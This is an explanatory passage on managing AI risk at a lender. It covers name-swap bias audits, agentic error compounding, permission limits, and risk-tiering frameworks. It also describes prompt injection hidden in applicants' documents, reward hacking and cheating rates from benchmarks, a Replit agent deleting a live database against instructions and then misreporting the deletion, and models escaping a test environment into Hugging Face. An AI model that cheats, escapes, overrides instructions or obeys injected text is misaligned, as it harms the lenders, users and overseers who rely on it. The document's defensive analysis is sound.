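Most bias audits of language models copy a method that economists developed for human recruiters. The auditor writes two identical applications, puts a typically Black name on one and a typically White name on the other, and compares the results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applications per model. They used real US job postings and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. For comparison, they cite a field experiment in which large American employers favoured White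 names by 1.6 percentage points.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the later models significantly favoured White names. Some showed no clear gap, and others favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points for a small Llama model. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80. The most recent OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap for either race or gender. The hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring also favoured women and Black candidates, by roughly three to five points. Findings from 2023 about bias against Black applicants are therefore a poor guide to current models, though a preference for Black applicants is also unequal treatment.

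A three-point gap in pass rates is more serious when few people pass. Pass rates of 56% and 53% give a ratio of 0.95, while rates of 10% and 7% give 0.70, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. A hiring tool that selects a few people from a large pool can therefore fail the benchmark with a gap that would barely affect the ratio of a lender's approval rates.

Newer models seem to have smaller gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, consumer lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned contrasts between groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the margin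 of error excluded a gap close to the three points found in the small Llama model.

The order in which applicants were listed had an estimated effect at least as large as that of any demographic group. The applicant listed first of four gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, though this was not clearly larger than the largest demographic effect. A lender that uses a model to rank files should still shuffle them first, since shuffling is easy.

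The same study shows why a simple audit can reassure a lender too easily. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked the purpose of the request, they usually identified it as a fairness test. This version of the test therefore can't measure a preference, but the ties don't prove that the models were hiding one, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by mixing the names across applications of different quality.

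The evidence on loans is more limited. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, gave an open Google model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no difference in approvals by applicant name. The model's internal numbers still differed between the two sets of names, so equal results under one prompt don't show that names have no effect on the model. An earlier mortgage audit, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), stated the applicant's race explicitly and found racial differences in the interest rates that models recommended. These differences were generally smaller when the prompt contained more detail about the loan.

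*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports that, in hiring, simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The effect of a prompt is hard to predict, so the tests a lender runs after each prompt change should include swapping applicants' names.

None of these audits would detect the problem with group B's bank statements, because they use the same documents for both groups to isolate the effect of a name. The extractor fails because the groups' documents differ. Tripathy and Buckmann mention that bias in a language model may carry over into a hybrid credit pipeline, but their own experiment had the model decide directly. A lender needs one test with swapped names and another with real files from each group.

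### What *Mobley v. Workday* is about

The most prominent American lawsuit over AI in hiring concerns software that is more like the extractor and scorecard than a chatbot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), one disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Of the other two features now in dispute, one measures how well an application fits a job and the other finds past applicants for recruiters.

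Gao and colleagues cite the case as a reason to audit language models, but Workday doesn't say in its description of the skills tool that the tool uses one. The age claim covers applications from September 2020 onward, starting two years before ChatGPT, so at least part of the dispute probably concerns older technology. A ruling would still matter to companies that use language models. The court has already accepted as plausible the claim that a vendor's tool can take part in a hiring decision by recommending some candidates over others, even if it can't reject anyone by itself.

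No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The May 2025 order provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge let most of the disputed claims go ahead. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs then asked for class status for claims about age, sex, disability and race, as *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reported in September. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for both motions.

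In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, Workday says its technology uses only qualifications and not protected traits. Even if true, this wouldn't rule out disparate impact, because the lender's extractor also uses only qualifications and still produces a ratio of 0.79. No public evidence so far shows that Workday's skill extraction has such a flaw.

Workday's stronger arguments are about evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly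 have been rejected everywhere. A proper test would compare pass rates by age for all applicants, including those hired, with the features on and off.

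## Agentic pipelines and how errors become actions

In the first two versions of the lender's system, the steps always run in the same order and end with a score. In the third, an agent chooses the steps, and it may also write to the applicant and release the loan. An error that would once have put a wrong score on a loan officer's screen can now produce a mistaken letter or payment.

### One application, step by step

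The agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that calls it in a loop. The software gives the model the goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, each with a description and the parameters it needs. The model writes a plan and a request to use one tool, such as looking up a company number in the register. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit that engineers have set. The bakery's application might go like this:

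| Step | Plan | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the file is complete | List documents | The tax return lacks a page |
| 2 | Get the missing page | Email the owner | The page arrives the next day |
| 3 | Read the figures | Extractor | Income $150,000, debt $120,000, two late payments |
| 4 | Confirm that the business exists | Company register | Active, same owner |
| 5 | Estimate the risk | Scorecard | 20%, below the cut-off |
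| 6 | Tell the owner | Send approval letter | Delivered |
| 7 | Pay out the loan | Transfer $50,000 | Completed |

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop at a service desk. A user writes that they can't get into their account. The agent verifies the user's identity, looks for failed logins, checks the account's status, starts an approved reset and records all this in the ticket. With earlier generative systems, the model might have suggested the reset, but a person would have carried it out.

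A validator can test every link of a hybrid pipeline, but not every route that an agent might take. An agent that can choose among three tools at each of ten steps has 59,049 (3¹⁰) possible routes. Because language models are nondeterministic, the agent may also take different routes for the same file on different days.

Errors can also spread further in an agentic pipeline. Suppose the extractor returns the $400,000 income of the owner's other company, and the score drops to 3%. In a hybrid pipeline, the mistake affects only the score. An agent might take the 3% as a reason to offer a larger loan and skip the bank statements, which would have exposed the mistake. Every later step could be reasonable given the information the agent had.

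Memory can carry an error into other files. Abuadbba and colleagues give the example of a false note that a certain type of security alert is always harmless, which leads an agent to dismiss real alerts repeatedly. If the lender's agent wrongly noted that a certain accountant always reports in thousands of dollars, it would multiply the income of each of that accountant's clients by 1,000. When several agents work together, one agent's mistaken summary can also pass between them until they all seem to have found it independently.

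The last difference is that some steps are hard to undo. The lender can delete a draft. It can correct a mistaken letter, but a business it wrongly refused may have borrowed elsewhere by then, or closed. It can recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient returns the money or a bank freezes it in time. A check is therefore most valuable just before the first step the lender can't easily reverse, which in the bakery's case is the approval letter.

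### How errors add up over a long run

If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for p = 99%, first without checks and then with a check that catches 80% of errors in time for the agent to correct them. The check reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2%.

| Steps | No check | Check that catches 80% of errors |
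|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 81.9% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would make at least one error in about four out of ten fifty-step runs. To get 99% of those runs right without a check, it could make only one error in about 5,000 steps.

The check helps this much only if the agent can correct the errors it catches. If the check instead stops the run and passes the file to a person, then of 1,000 fifty-step runs, about 331 stop, 605 finish correctly and 64 finish with an unnoticed error. A check that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps would also add to the work by interrupting about 40% of the runs that contained no error.

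Steps in a real pipeline aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Errors tend to cluster in difficult files. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 90% of applications but gets 10% of steps wrong on the other 10%, which contain bad scans. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of fifty-step runs now succeed, compared with 60% if errors were independent. However, the agent gets almost none of the files with bad scans entirely right, so those applicants fare much worse than the average.

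Agents can also catch their own errors. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched by product name instead.

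In another task, Sonnet 4.5 looked up a customer under an email address it had invented. The search failed, and the model corrected itself. This was partly luck, because if the invented address had belonged to another customer, the search would have returned a normal record. Agents recover most easily from errors that produce an empty result or an error message. The error involving the owner's other company produces neither, because $400,000 is a plausible income.

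Checks can also miss the same errors. If a second check caught 80% of whatever the first one missed, the success rate over fifty steps would rise from 90% to 98%. But if both checks use the same language model and misread the same documents, the second adds almost nothing, just as repeated answers from one model added little to a single answer. Comparing the extracted income with the deposits in the bank statements is likely to catch more errors, because it uses different evidence.

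The lender should therefore measure complete runs instead of multiplying error rates. It can have the agent process old applications in a copy of its systems, with simulated replies from applicants, and compare the final actions with the correct ones. If 90 of 100 runs are right, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The full records of those runs, called trajectories, show where the other ten went wrong and which successful runs depended on luck.

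### How companies keep runs short

Most companies have limited how far errors compound by keeping agent runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, draws on interviews with 20 teams with deployed agents and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. For 60 of these, developers reported how many steps the system ran before a person intervened. Of those 60, 68% ran for at most ten steps and 47% for fewer than five.

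Developers also set the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20 case studies. For example, a system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent works out how to complete each task but can't change the order, so the system is close to a hybrid pipeline. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated sandbox with strict automated tests of the results.

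Only 31 respondents described their evaluation methods, and they could name more than one. Of these, 74% relied mainly on people to judge whether outputs were correct, and about half used a language model as a judge, usually together with human review. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers), and some of them couldn't easily build one. The insurance team learned about errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals. Frequent human review therefore partly substitutes for tests, although people who approve many actions in a row may stop reading them closely.

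Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models through a provider. Their prompts and tests depended on how particular models behaved, so a newer model could break a working agent. For this reason, one team kept old models running alongside the new ones. The lender would face the same problem as with its message sorter, but a changed model could now alter the steps the agent takes on an application as well as the label a message gets.

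These percentages shouldn't be taken as market shares, because Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own networks and events, and companies chose whether to take part. The data is also a year old, and models have improved since. Still, agents with broad autonomy were rare in the Bank of England's 2026 survey, so British financial firms, at least, don't seem to have loosened their limits on agents much.

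### What current agents can do, and how often they cheat

The best agents are far more capable than those in the Berkeley study. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. A year later, the leading models met it on about a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Anthropic then reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

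These are whole projects, usually harder and less repetitive than a loan file, so a lender can't conclude that its agent would fail on 59% of applications. But agents may also fail at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The customer-support tests by Ritchie and colleagues are now useful mainly for the kinds of failure they recorded. The best model of December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Weak models often entered the wrong value in a tool's parameters, such as a loyalty tier for a customer number. When stronger models failed, it was mostly because they missed an obvious conclusion. GPT-5 found a message from a parent who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, but did not classify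 it as a return. A lender's agent could similarly retrieve a letter in which a business owner mentions moving out of their shop, then approve a loan that assumes the shop is still open.

A capable agent can also satisfy the measure of success without doing the work. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "reward hacking" for this problem in training, where a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. If the lender counts an application as complete once every document slot has a file, an agent that can't get the debt statement could make the application count as complete by uploading the tax return a second time.

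The AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of such behaviour in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the cheating rate across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives higher cheating rates. IT Brew reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest rate, then 39% for the next model and 78% for Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok in both tests, but its rate differs almost threefold between them. A lender cannot use either test to predict how often an agent would cheat on its loan files, where the loopholes are different. The results are more useful for choosing which models to test first.

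CheatBench researcher Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Mazeika also warned that training may teach models to avoid monitors. A lender shouldn't rely on the agent's own report that a task is finished. Separate software can check that the file in the debt slot is a debt statement, and the agent shouldn't be able to change that software or its results.

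### Instructions hidden in documents

The failures described so far have been accidental, but applicants supply most of the text that the lender's agent reads, and some have a reason to manipulate the agent. An applicant could try prompt injection, for instance by adding a line in tiny white type to a bank statement, telling the agent to record no late payments and to leave the line out of its summary. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls such an attack "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions.

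People were fooling classifiers long before this. Spammers misspell words so that a filter lets their messages through. A business with the bakery's debts and income but three late payments scores 31%. It could get just below the 25% cut-off by claiming about $37,500 more income than it has. Such evasion changes the input to get a wrong label. The worst result is an output the classifier could have produced anyway, here a low score for a risky business.

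Prompt injection can change an agent's task. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format reliably separates commands from data. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the provider and deployer, but this learned tendency can fail. A successful attacker can trigger anything the agent has permission to do, including actions unrelated to the document. The attacker also needs less technical knowledge than someone trying to work out a classifier's weights, because ordinary sentences can be enough.

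*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent emails. A marketing email contained a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user saw a summary that didn't mention the deadline.

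The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to fool. A real attacker should expect a lower success rate from a single attempt, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to cause, while an applicant would have to guess how the lender's agent works.

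But a persistent attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A lender would probably notice one business applying 200 times, but 200 businesses could each try a text they had found online. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so such texts could spread.

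The best models have become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that in a spring 2025 competition, indirect attacks through websites, PDFs or emails worked 27.1% of the time, and all 22 models failed at least once. Late that year, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's estimate that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time with ten attempts. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The tests used different scenarios and attacks, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

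In the same tracker, the figure for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. If the 15 attacks were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time against the Gemini model and 17% against the Nvidia one. Open models generally did worse, so a lender that chooses one to prevent a provider from withdrawing it may get an agent that is easier to hijack. The lender should test the particular model before letting it read applicants' documents.

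### Permissions and the possible damage

Even an attack success rate of 0.16% is too high if one successful attack can empty an account, while a much higher rate may be tolerable for an agent that only drafts summaries. The language model can only request actions. The software that carries them out can block a request, and its rules apply whether or not the model has been hijacked. The table shows how the worst result of one hijacked run grows with the agent's permissions.

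| What the agent may do | Worst result of one hijacked run |
|---|---|
| Read one applicant's file and draft a summary | A misleading summary |
| Read all files and send emails | Other applicants' data goes to the attacker |
| Send decisions to applicants | A false approval or refusal |
| Pay an approved amount to a verified account | One bad loan |
| Pay any amount to any account | The lender's whole balance |

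An agent is riskier when it can both search every file and send emails. If it can't send anything, it has no direct way to leak the files, and if it can see only one file, it has little to leak.

Abuadbba and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and strictly separating tools that read from tools that act. Pan and colleagues found similar limits in use. One agent for software operations writes bug reports but can't change the live system. Another has the same access rights as the employee it works for, so a junior employee can't use it to open files reserved for managers. Teams had often set such limits for reliability, with security as a side effect, even though 69% of surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

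The lender can also separate the component that reads documents from the one that acts. A language model without tools reads the bakery's file and can return only three numbers. Another component can send letters and payments but receives only those numbers. A command hidden in the file to pay another account can't pass through a field for annual income. The applicant could still make the model return a false income, but this is ordinary evasion, which the lender can look for by comparing the figure with other records.

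This design makes the agent less useful. It couldn't consider the owner's letter about the flood, because free text passed from the reader to the acting component can carry an instruction. The lender might send such letters to a person and let the agent handle files where numbers are enough.

Payments need their own rules. Before paying, the payment software can check the scorecard's records for a score below 25%, rather than rely on the score the agent reports. It can also restrict payments to accounts that staff have verified. With limits of $50,000 per loan and $500,000 per day, a hijacked agent could lose at most $500,000 in a day. Not every commercial product sets such limits. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency on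 customers' accounts. The service has no built-in loss limit, so customers have to limit the funds in a subaccount themselves.

Filters and better training are still useful as additional layers because they reduce how often attacks reach the permissions. But Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence keep getting past it, and Help Net Security reports tests in which layered protections failed once attackers targeted each filter in turn. By contrast, an attacker can't change a payment limit with clever wording.

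### What went wrong in three incidents

News reports often describe any failure that involves an AI system as an AI failure. To learn from an incident, a company needs to know which steps depended on a language model and which would have been dangerous even without one.

In the largest recent case, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group (TechRadar, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*, 2026), and North Korea denied it. The table is based on Binance's preliminary findings (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026).

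| Date | What the attackers did | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected an engineer's computer with a tampered installer. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | Held a fake job interview and got another employee to download an infected coding assignment | None reported |
| 20 October | Took control of two more engineers' computers and found a permission to deploy software | An internal AI tool helped them do it |
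| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program that launched the wallet attack | None reported |

On 30 October, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI in the attack. Four days later, Binance reported that the attack had spread from one computer to others through the AI tool. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), Binance did not conclude that the AI made the transfers itself, and was inviting outside experts to check its findings.

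It is unclear from the press accounts how the attackers used the tool. They may have used prompt injection, or the tool may have had access that the compromised employee lacked. A model that resists injection would help in the first case but not the second, where the attackers would have given the tool instructions through an employee's computer.

Most of the attack needed no language model. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal lists the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions. The attackers might have found another way into the two computers without the AI tool, but that access would probably have been much less useful without the deployment permission. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that a secure key hardly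 matters once attackers control the software that is allowed to sign with it. Likewise, keeping a lender's bank password secret hardly matters once attackers control its payment agent.

The theft also shows how little time there may be to reverse an action. Most of the transfers took about 20 minutes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*. Companies such as Tether and Circle, which issue digital currencies and can freeze them, helped block about $2.7 billion. Another $1.4 billion was in bitcoin, which nobody can freeze. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that on the Ethereum network the attackers could keep moving funds even after Binance had halted withdrawals. An emergency stop for an agent should therefore also cancel any permissions the agent has granted to other accounts or programs.

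A smaller incident in July 2025 involved no attacker. According to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent, the agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes. It then wrote, wrongly, that the deletion was permanent. The language model made both errors, but letting a development tool write to live data was an ordinary engineering failure. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a standard precaution that long predates language models.

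Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models left a test environment unnoticed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article presents the case as an example of reward hacking. Better isolation of the test environment would have stopped the break-in, though a better-behaved model might not have attempted it. When the lender tests its agent on old applications, it should remove live passwords and outside network connections from the test copy and make sure the payment tool can't move real money.

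## How the identification of risks has to change

Banks have long identified model risks by keeping a list of their models. Staff record each model's purpose, rate how much it matters, and test it before first use and at intervals afterwards. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. Banks test material models thoroughly, but they may do little more with immaterial ones than list them and watch for changes that would make them material.

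The lender's scorecard estimates the probability of default on small-business loans, handles 1,000 applications a month, and is highly material. Its entry fits on one page, with room for everything that determines a decision: three inputs, their weights, a constant and the cut-off.

### What a model inventory leaves out

A page like this goes out of date quickly when the system is an agent. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) explains why the standard inventory fields stop working. The table applies its points to the lender.

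| Inventory field | Scorecard | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimating default | Whatever its current instructions tell it to do |
| Inputs | Three numbers | Applicants' documents, register entries, results from other components |
| Outputs | A probability | Letters, payments and other actions |
| Validation status | Holds until the formula or the market changes | Can lapse when the provider updates the base model |

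An employee can change what an agent does by editing its instructions, without anyone recording a change to a model. The standard fields also omit permissions, so two agents with the same purpose and accuracy can have identical entries even if one can only read accounts and the other can empty them.

The definition of a model can also cause banks to miss risks. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software from that definition. It also puts generative and agentic AI outside its scope, although the Federal Reserve still expects banks to find suitable controls for them. Under this guidance, the lender's hybrid pipeline contains only one model, the scorecard, which is the component that hasn't changed. The list of models would omit the extractor, its prompt, and the line of code that turns a blank into a zero, even though that line alone can change a decision.

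The guidance tells banks to consider risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models, but most of the lender's new dependencies are between a model and something else, such as a prompt, a folder of documents or a password.

### A procedure for the whole system

The lender can find these risks by starting from the path of an application instead of a list of models. The procedure has five steps:

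1. Draw every component and every flow of data between components.
2. List what can go wrong at each boundary.
3. Rate each failure by its consequence, by how easily the lender can reverse it, and by how much the system does before a person looks.
4. Name an owner for each component and one for the whole system.
5. Define which changes require a new assessment.

The drawing of the hybrid pipeline starts with the applicant's documents. They go to software that turns scans into text, then to the provider's base model, which also receives the lender's prompt and schema. Ordinary code converts the units, the scorecard calculates the risk, and a loan officer reads the result. The drawing of the agent also needs to include the company register, the email account, the payment system, the passwords for each, and any notes the agent keeps between applications.

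The map in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom), which draws on 62 interviews with data and technology executives at 41 organisations, is a good check for missing parts. It covers the training data, the base model, the user's prompt, the company's standing instructions, the output, and what a person does with the output, and then adds retrieved data and agents' tools. In one example, a retrieval system shows a hiring manager the pay of senior executives. The manager always had permission to open those files but would never have found them. The lender could have the same problem if a loan officer's assistant searched a shared drive full of other applicants' tax returns. A drawing would show the line from those files to the loan officer before anyone ran a search.

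The map also separates embedded risks, which come with the technology, from enacted risks, which a company creates by how it sets up and uses it. The lender can deal with embedded risks by choosing its provider carefully, testing the model independently and negotiating for notice of changes. It can deal with enacted risks itself, by changing prompts, permissions and review. Many failures involve both kinds, so the distinction is more useful for deciding what to do about a risk than for classifying risks. For example, GPT-5.5's tendency to invent customer reactions came with the model, but the developer's schema largely determined how often it invented them.

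### Listing what can go wrong at each boundary

For each connection on the drawing, the lender can ask whether the content could be wrong, whether the receiving component could misinterpret it, and whether the sender could change without the receiver's owner knowing. Between the extractor and the scorecard, for example, the extractor could invent a figure, the scorecard could treat a monthly income as an annual one, or a model update could raise the rate of false flags. The agent could also treat a sentence in an applicant's bank statement as an instruction.

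Published taxonomies help staff think of risks they would otherwise overlook. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy, which groups risks by whether they arise in the input, during inference (when the model runs), in the output, or outside the technology. The taxonomy also links its entries to those in other taxonomies, so a company that has filed a problem under "hallucination" can find what NIST lists as "confabulation". The accompanying software uses a language model to suggest which risks apply to a use that staff describe.

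NIST's generative AI profile, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists twelve categories of risk. Several matter to a lender, including confabulation, data privacy, harmful bias and information security, while others, such as information about chemical or nuclear weapons, hardly do. The category closest to the lender's problem is "value chain and component integration", because it covers components from other companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) also describes reliance on third-party models, systems and data as one of the profile's general themes. But none of the twelve category names refers to actions or permissions, so a lender that worked only from the headings could easily miss the agent's ability to pay out money.

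The lender has to turn each general heading into a specific failure. "Hallucination" is of little use to staff because it applies to every language model. They can work out which files to test from an entry such as "The extractor returns zero late payments when the letter is missing, and the scorecard treats this as a clean record."

Bank validators already have a structure for such tests, consisting of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by Wells Fargo employees in a personal capacity, keeps this structure and extends it. Under conceptual soundness, validators also review what is known about the base model, examine the choice of prompt, and compare the system with a simpler method. Under outcomes analysis, they look for hallucinations and offensive language,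 reword inputs to see whether the output changes, and search for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. The comparison with a simpler method is especially valuable, because ordinary software might read applicants' reports as accurately as a language model if most of the lender's applicants use the same four accounting programs.

The framework is better suited to a system that writes summaries than to one that extracts figures. Its stated focus is generated text, and one of its controls requires a qualified person to review a model's output before it enters any automated workflow. Under this control, the lender would need someone to check every extracted field before the scorecard ran. That might be safer, but it would use up much of the time the extractor was meant to save. A lender that wants to check only a sample needs the separate tests of the extractor and of the whole pipeline.

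### Rating the failures

The risk rating has to cover reversibility and autonomy as well as the size of the loss, because a lender can delete a wrong draft but can't easily take back an approval letter.

Two recent methods combine these factors in very different ways. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and memory. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, however low its other scores are. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a formula:

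R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of an error, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool that only reads internal data has a weight of 0.5, and one whose actions are irreversible has a weight of 5. A total score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

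If the lender's agent can pay out loans without review, I is 10 and A is 5, so R is at least 30 and both methods put the agent in the top tier. If a person has to approve every action, A falls to 1, and the highest possible R is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. The formula puts every agent with full human approval in the lowest tier, no matter how much money it can move. This makes sense only if the approver reliably catches mistakes. ARC keeps the agent in the top tier because the agent can execute transactions.

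ARC has the opposite weakness. Access to regulated data also scores 3, so an assistant that only summarises applicants' financial records would probably share a tier with the payment agent. Liu and colleagues rate seven typical agents as illustrations, and put four in the top tier and none in the lowest. The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They give their example of a transaction agent, a type that can make purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, which is the score for a read-only or advisory tool. Their rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, which would move the agent from the middle tier to the top.

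The lender would do better to set the tier by the worst result it can't reverse, and to let autonomy raise the tier but never lower it. The payment agent then stays in the top tier with or without an approver, and the lender has to test the approver like any other control. A tool that summarises one file for a loan officer can go in the middle tier.

A component's rating also needs to be at least as high as that of anything that depends on its output. The extractor only reads documents, but its output feeds a credit decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj record such dependencies as a graph, and if one agent fails its tests, software blocks every agent that uses its results directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. This result follows from the blocking rule, so it shows that the software tracks dependencies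 correctly, but not that blocking prevents losses.

### Owners and changes

The credit department can be solely responsible for the scorecard, but control of the agent is split among a product team that writes the prompt, a provider that maintains the base model and IT staff who grant the permissions. If each looks after only its own part, nobody is responsible for how the parts interact.

One likely result is what van der Meulen and colleagues call autonomy creep. The lender's agent might draft letters in January, send requests for missing documents in March, and send approvals for loans under $10,000 in June. Each step looks small to the person who allows it, but by June the agent is making credit decisions, and nobody has assessed the combined change. An owner of the whole system can compare the June permissions with those in the last assessment.

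The lender should decide in advance how much work each kind of change requires:

- After an edit to the prompt or schema, staff rerun the test files and compare the decisions.
- After an update to the base model, they repeat the tests of the extractor, the full pipeline and the agent's complete runs.
- After a new tool, permission or payment limit, they also rate the failures again.
- After a new type of document or a new use for an output, they redraw the affected part of the system.

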